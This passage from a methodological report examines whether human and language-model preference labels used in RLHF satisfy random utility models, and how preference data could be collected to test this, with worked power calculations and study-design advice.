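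Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no real preference to report. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases include only repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on judgements about what each prompt could reasonably evoke.

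In PluriHarms, annotators rated differently worded versions of the same request. 17% of the ratings on pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just noise around a common average. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

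Random utility models cannot settle whether an annotator's choices reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. But they point out that these models don't distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, or from a response to wording or display order. Someone who answers at random satisfies a random utility model perfectly, so passing the test is no evidence that a person has preferences. A failure could be due to wording if the prompt changes slightly between choice sets.

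Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what annotators' judgements are supposed to represent (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process described above). He distinguishes three possible roles:

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge.
- Evidence: annotators provide information about facts, or about what a community believes or prefers.
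- Authority: annotators help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

The annotators' role determines whether random utility is the right hypothesis to test. If annotators are extending the designers' preferences, disagreement is error. The natural model is then a single preference order plus mistakes, and the distribution of annotators' own preferences matters little. If annotators provide evidence about a community's preferences, the developer wants to know the distribution, and Coyne recommends recording the percentage who chose each response instead of the majority's choice. On the authority model, he argues that annotators should be a random or representative sample of the population. Randomly assigning those people to choice sets would also make it possible to test random utility.

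Real projects mix these roles. Coyne reports that OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning their 2022 model InstructGPT to their own preferences. They also counted it against prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In Anthropic's project of the same year, annotators interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and were not selected for agreement with the company. In both projects, however, staff discussed difficult cases with annotators in a shared chat. An answer there can change many people's later labels, so the labels are not independent even when different people give them.

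### Language models as raters

A researcher can easily ask a language model the same question hundreds of times in separate sessions, so that its earlier answers can't influence later ones. Chawla and colleagues used this approach to test seven models with publicly available weights, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. The four tasks, each with 50 items, were to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task under four versions of the prompt and in both display orders, giving several answers each time.

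The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues order the items by their average share of wins. For every triple, they calculate how far the first item's probability of beating the third falls below the larger of two probabilities, that the first beats the second and that the second beats the third. They count zero if there is no shortfall, and average the results over all 19,600 triples. To estimate how large this average would be by chance, they fit a curve in which the probability of winning depends only on the gap between two items' average shares, and simulate 1,000 datasets from it.

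The observed shortfall was significantly larger than expected by chance for nearly all combinations of model and task. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the prompt and display order held fixed, the median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 on city populations) to 9 points (OLMo 3 on the runaway car). Every result was still significant at the 5% level.

They call this a rejection of random utility models, which they define as models that add independent, identically distributed noise to a fixed score for each item. In this report's terms, they reject independent-noise models. The difference matters because they propose a mixture model as the alternative. In it, each answer begins with a random draw of one of up to five sets of scores. The answer is then a coin flip with some probability, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry with those scores.

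This mixture is a random utility model in the general sense, because it averages Bradley-Terry models and coin flips with the same weights for every pair. It can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity but not the triangle inequality. If Chawla and colleagues are right about where the inconsistencies come from, a random utility model describes these language models' choices.

Their results on the mixture give this view some support but don't establish it. They hid all the answers on a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. The mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. But they did not compare it with any model that violates random utility. Some estimates of the number of sets of scores also came close to the maximum of five, and in their simulations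 the method recovered the true scores less well when there were five sets.

A mixture can explain errors of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two sets of scores with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the set with the largest weight. Among triples that include Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples.

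The same data would allow a direct test of the triangle inequality, because they include repeated answers for every pair, but two details of the procedure could cause false rejections. First, Chawla and colleagues replaced the items' names with random letters, and each pair keeps the same two letters throughout in the algorithm printed in their appendix. If a language model tends to choose some letters over others, this would shift the pair's choice probability, and more samples would not remove the error. They checked for effects of prompt and display order, but only suggest a similar check for the letters. Second, they discarded answers that did not name one of the two letters. If a model refuses to answer some pairs more often in one state than in another, the mixture of states that produced the remaining answers will differ between pairs. Both problems would also affect their test of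 strong stochastic transitivity.

### Reading probabilities directly

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read choice probabilities directly from the output of seven of their 12 models, as Song and colleagues did. These probabilities come from logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next word or symbol. For the other five, whose developers don't publish the weights, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times. All the questions were about investment portfolios with different average returns and risks.

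Buchanan and Foster prove that the conversion from scores to probabilities is equivalent to a random utility model with Gumbel noise. For a single choice set, this equivalence doesn't show whether a model is consistent, because any set of positive probabilities can be represented this way. They acknowledge that consistency depends on whether the scores stay the same when the choice set changes.

Buchanan and Foster found strong position bias. When both portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put almost all the probability on one position, while the least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, split about 58 to 42. To correct for this bias, they present each pair in both orders and average the log odds, which differs from averaging the probabilities. For example, if the first position adds 8 to an option's log odds and the better portfolio has an advantage of 2, the model chooses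 the better portfolio almost always when it comes first and 0.2% of the time when it comes second. These probabilities average 50%, but the corrected log odds of 2 correspond to 88%. The correction recovers a preference that random display order would hide, but the model does not choose the better portfolio 88% of the time in either order.

With this correction, between 86% and 100% of the triples they scored satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, depending on the model. The models did worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Buchanan and Foster tested by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and measuring how much the odds between the original two changed. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average score on their index, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

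A violation of this condition doesn't generally contradict random utility, but such a large one probably does when the third option is clearly inferior. Suppose a and b are equally likely to be chosen at first, and adding c multiplies the odds of a over b by 15. Among choices of a or b, a's share rises from 50% to 94%. Regularity requires that adding c not raise a's overall probability, so c would have to take at least 47% of all choices, even though it is worse than both. Buchanan and Foster test six other conditions, but their design includes the choice sets needed to test regularity. The test should use each model's actual choice probabilities, averaged over all display orders, because a model with a strong position bias may choose c for its position.

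When researchers read probabilities from logits, whether a model satisfies random utility can depend on the temperature, a number they set to control how random the answers are. Buchanan and Foster use a temperature of 1. Suppose that at this temperature, a model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a with probability 60% each. The sum is 1.8, which random utility allows. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises each probability to 69% and the sum to 2.08, so the same model now violates random utility. As the temperature rises, the probabilities for every pair approach 1/2, so every model passes at a high enough temperature. Any claim that a language model satisfies or violates random utility should therefore state the temperature.

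### Can a model's answers replace people's?

Repeated samples from one model can test random utility for that model, at that temperature and with that prompt. Even a thousand samples come from only one rater, so they give no information about how preferences vary between people unless the model's variation happens to match theirs.

The evidence suggests that labels from a group of language models often don't reproduce how people's preferences split. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on pairs of responses to 300 prompts. Human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, while different language models agreed more than 90% of the time. If every pair had the same split, these figures would correspond to majorities of about 89% and 95%, so a group of models would underestimate how many people hold the minority view. Agreement between people and models was close to 80% and in some cases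 as high as 90%. That may be good enough for choosing the more popular response, but a test of random utility also requires the share of people who prefer it.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers on the runaway car. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other people of high status, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Gemma 4 31B had only one component, which resembled the largest human one, so sampling it more often would never reveal the other two groups. Gemma 3 12B gave more varied answers, but its components did not match any of the human ones.

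A panel of models creates a different problem if each model assigns scores. In PersonalLLM, one of the datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the annotators are reward models with different objectives, and each votes for the response it scores higher. Scores cannot form a cycle, so each reward model has a fixed order, apart from ties. The vote shares therefore come from a mixture of orders and would satisfy random utility even if the people the panel represents did not.

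## How should preference data be collected so that random utility can be tested?

Most of the datasets described above lack either shared options or repeated labels, because their creators had other purposes. A project that already pays raters to compare chatbot responses could collect both, mainly by changing the questions it asks rather than adding more.

### Choosing the hypothesis and the options

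The researcher first has to decide whether the hypothesis is about a population or about individuals. Testing individuals requires each person to answer the same questions many times, which is difficult when the options are paragraphs of text that people remember. Individual tests work better when the options are short, such as lotteries, or when the subjects are language models. When people compare chatbot responses, testing the population hypothesis is usually more practical.

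The smallest useful unit is a triad, meaning one prompt with three fixed responses that raters compare in all three pairs. To test regularity, some raters must also choose the best of the three. The three pairs and the full set are together enough to test everything that random utility implies for three options.

Three similar responses are unlikely to produce a violation, so decoys are more promising. McCausland and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by Rieskamp and co-authors in which the asymmetric dominance effect was the only documented violation of regularity, though with extensive evidence. For example, chatbot response a could be accurate but dull, b lively but slightly wrong, and the decoy c as dull as a, with accuracy between that of a and b. Response c is then worse than a, but not clearly worse than b.

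### Assigning raters and keeping records

Suppose there are 20 triads and 300 raters. For each triad, the researcher randomly splits the raters into three groups of 100 and gives each group one of its three pairs. Every rater sees each prompt once and gives 20 labels. The three groups come from the same pool, so their choice probabilities describe the same population. No rater labels two pairs from one triad, so the labels within a triad are independent as long as the raters don't confer. Each rater should see the prompts in a random order, with the two responses in random positions.

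This arrangement can't show whether any one rater's choices are cyclic. For that, the researcher can ask some raters to label all three pairs in a few extra triads, with other prompts in between. A few repeats of the same pair, spaced out in the same way, help to separate raters' own inconsistency from disagreement between them. If each of the 300 raters repeats one question and about 85% give the same answer, the standard error of that figure is about 2 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses in half of the repeats would also show how much of the inconsistency comes from position.

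The dataset should record who gave each label, when, in which display order and in which batch. A batch is a group of items that the same raters label. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that none of the annotation datasets it assessed had batch identifiers, and that researchers can't always reconstruct them.

Without rater identifiers, an analyst can't correct for labels being clustered by rater. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this clustering by resampling real ratings to simulate comparisons between two AI models. One of their datasets contained social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation drew new raters for every comment, 500 labels were enough to detect a difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch's raters together, as in the real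 data, the same comparison needed 2,500 labels.

Before looking at the labels, the researcher should write down which inequalities to test, how to correct for testing several of them, when to stop collecting data, and which raters or answers to exclude. A pilot can help choose the triads, but its labels must not count towards the test. Suppose 200 triads all have a true sum of 2, the most that random utility allows, and the pilot collects ten labels per pair. The 20 triads with the highest observed sums will average about 2.45 by chance alone.

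### Three ways to spend 6,000 labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on building a large preference dataset, a human label on one pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, 6,000 labels would cost between $600 and $4,200.

| Design | Prompts | Labels per pair | Possible test | Violation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | 6,000 | 1 | None | None |
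| Separate triads | 2,000 | 1 | Share of cyclic triads | True share of 36% |
| Repeated triads | 20 | 100 | Each triangle sum | True sum of 2.2, before correction for 20 tests |

The 6,000 unrelated pairs test nothing, since a random utility model fits them whatever the raters choose.

The 2,000 separate triads allow only a pooled test. Under random utility, the expected cyclic share is at most 1/3, and a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when the true share is about 36%. The share would be about that high if the favourites in every triad formed a cycle and each won 69% of the time. If the researcher has predicted the direction of each cycle, a test of the average triangle sum is more sensitive and can detect a true average of about 2.05. These figures assume 6,000 independent labels.

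With 20 triads and 100 independent raters per pair, the researcher can test each triangle sum separately. The variance of an observed share is p(1 − p)/100. When the true sum is 2, the variance of the observed sum is largest if all three probabilities are 2/3, which gives

3 × (2/3 × 1/3)/100 ≈ 0.0067,

and a standard error of about 0.08. A one-sided 5% test therefore rejects random utility when the observed sum exceeds about 2.13. If the true sum is 2.2, this happens about 80% of the time. The researcher doesn't need to predict the direction, because a cycle in the other direction would produce a sum below 1. The two limits are about 12 standard errors apart, so checking both hardly changes the rate of false rejections.

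If a researcher tests 20 triads at the 5% level and all the true sums are exactly 2, one triad will fail by chance on average. To keep the chance of any false rejection below 5%, the researcher can test each triad at 0.25%, which raises the rejection threshold to about 2.23. Power then falls to about 35% for a true sum of 2.2 and reaches 80% only when the true sum is about 2.3.

The pooled test can miss strong violations that affect only some triads. Suppose a tenth of triads have a cycle in which each favourite wins 90% of the time, while raters choose at random in the others. The expected cyclic share is only about 30%, so the pooled test has almost no chance of rejecting random utility. Among 20 repeated triads, an average of two would have the strong cycle. Their true win probabilities around the cycle sum to 2.7, so the repeated-triad test would almost certainly detect them. But 20 triads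 are a small sample of prompts, and if they are selected at random, there is a 12% chance that none has the strong cycle.

### Labels needed for each violation

The table shows how many independent labels each choice set needs for 80% power. The last three rows are about regularity and give the rise in an option's share when a third option is added to the pair. All the tests are one-sided, and the last column is for testing each inequality at the 0.25% significance level.

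| True violation | Labels per choice set, one test at 5% | Labels per choice set, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle sum of 2.1 | 400 | 880 |
| Triangle sum of 2.2 | 100 | 220 |
| Triangle sum of 2.4 | 25 | 50 |
| Share rises from 50% to 55% | 1,230 | 2,650 |
| Share rises from 50% to 60% | 300 | 660 |
| Share rises from 50% to 70% | 75 | 160 |

For the rise from 50% to 60%, 300 labels per choice set give the difference between the two shares a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The test rejects regularity when the observed rise exceeds about 6.7 points. At this rate, 6,000 labels are enough for ten such comparisons, each with one pair and one set of three, or for five triads with all four choice sets. Detecting a violation half as large takes roughly four times as many labels.

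The same triangle calculations apply to one person's repeated choices, if those choices are independent. To detect a sum of 2.4, the person would have to choose from each of the three pairs about 25 times, which is feasible for lotteries but probably not for essays.

### The cost of using fewer prompts

Twenty prompts are far too few to train a reward model. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues describe, a label provides information about the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers. A triad supplies only two independent differences, because the third is the sum of the other two. Twenty triads supply at most 40, however many people label them, but the scoring formula for LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights to estimate. The 6,000 unrelated pairs could supply enough differences to estimate all the weights.

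Moderate repetition requires less data, but how much less depends on what the data are for. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two AI models whose outputs were meant to match human ratings. One model reproduced the raters' distribution of answers, the other was slightly off, and the total number of labels was fixed. Summarizing the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to match the majority's verdict and more raters per item to match the spread of opinion. Matching the spread often required more than ten raters per item. With the right split between items and raters per item, about 1,000 labels could be enough.

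*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel would label emotions and found that spreading a fixed budget of labels across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly. In one dataset, one additional label on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583, but the next reduced it by only 0.221. This doesn't contradict the results on the spread of opinion, because covering many items and accurately estimating the distribution for each item are different goals.

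Triads also need three responses per prompt instead of two, but this may have little downside. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) varied the number of responses per prompt in test sets for reward models, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more responses, a reward model's accuracy on the test set better predicted how well a chatbot performs when it generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The gains quickly diminished, and chatbots trained by reinforcement learning showed no significant gain. The labels were simulated with Bradley-Terry noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about raters whose choices violate that model.

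Reward model training depends on more than the number of pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs (1.8% of the 16 million available) beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But this compared careful selection with volume. None of these studies compares repeated labels with new prompts using the same number of training labels, so it remains uncertain how much repeating labels would harm a reward model.

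A sensible compromise is to collect repeated labels only for a small audit sample. If a project with 100,000 labels spends 6,000 of them on 20 triads, 94,000 remain for new prompts. Even if the audit labels contributed nothing to training, an estimation error that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels would rise by only about 3%. The researcher should draw the audit prompts at random from the same source as the project's other prompts and generate the responses in the same way, so that the results are relevant to the rest of the project.

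The audit should not use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that will improve the reward model most. Liu and colleagues explain that such methods avoid pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, and that some also choose annotators for their expertise. Avoiding those pairs would leave out the strongest cycles, and matching annotators to questions would undo the random assignment.

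### What response times can add

Response times take almost no extra effort to record, but standard preference datasets leave them out, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out. People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can show how strong a preference is, which the choices alone do not.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses this link to study one person's repeated choices. In its model, the strength of the person's preference varies from choice to choice. They choose x if the strength is positive and y if it is negative, and they answer faster the further it is from zero. Suppose the person chooses x at least as often as y within every time limit, and more often within some. Then strong preferences for x are at least as common as equally strong preferences for y,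 so the average strength favours x, whatever the distribution of the noise.

Under random utility, the strength is the difference between two utilities. Around a triangle, the average differences cancel:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

The average utility differences between a and b, b and c, and c and a sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. If response times reveal an average preference for a over b, b over c, and c over a, no random utility model in which stronger preferences produce faster choices fits the data, even if the probabilities of those three choices sum to less than 2.

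The example of the doctoral student who meets his adviser on campus shows the difference. Suppose the adviser's utilities for her first, second and third-ranked places are always 3, 2 and 1. On two days out of three, she prefers a to b by 1 point, and on the third she prefers b to a by 2. The average difference is zero, and she should choose b less often than a, but faster. Her choices form a majority cycle, but her response times would not reveal an average preference for either place.

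Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing sets of lottery choices. Among the cycles of options for which response times revealed a preference on every pair, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were intransitive. The method still needs repeated choices, and the link between preference strength and response speed must be the same each time the person sees a pair. Pooling fast and slow raters would violate this condition, because a quick answer might reflect the rater rather than the strength of the preference.

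*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a method for estimating a population's average preference from anonymous raters who each answer only once. The method weights each choice by a function of its response time, then averages the weighted choices. It assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide. It also assumes that every rater has utilities, so it does not test whether they do.

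Response times could also help with training. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards if the method uses only choices, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. When a preference is very strong, almost every label is the same, so the labels reveal little about how strong it is. Their experiments used images, and with long chatbot responses a researcher would first have to separate reading time from decision time.

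### Reporting data that already exist

A researcher with one label per pair can still report how often raters chose the longer response, or how accurately a reward model predicts labels that it was not trained on. If the pairs form triads, the researcher can also report the share that are cyclic. For unrelated pairs, a careful report might read:

Each pair of responses received one label, and no response appeared in more than one pair. A random utility model would fit any labels collected this way, so these data are not evidence for or against random utility. The Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 70% of held-out labels correctly, but this does not show that raters have consistent preferences.

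Even with better designs, a rejection of random utility needs careful wording, because mistakes alone can cause one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always prefers x to y and y to z, but makes mistakes 5% of the time on each of those pairs and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. The triangle sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. A researcher who finds such a sum can report that no single distribution over preference orders explains the choices, but not that the raters' preferences are cyclic.
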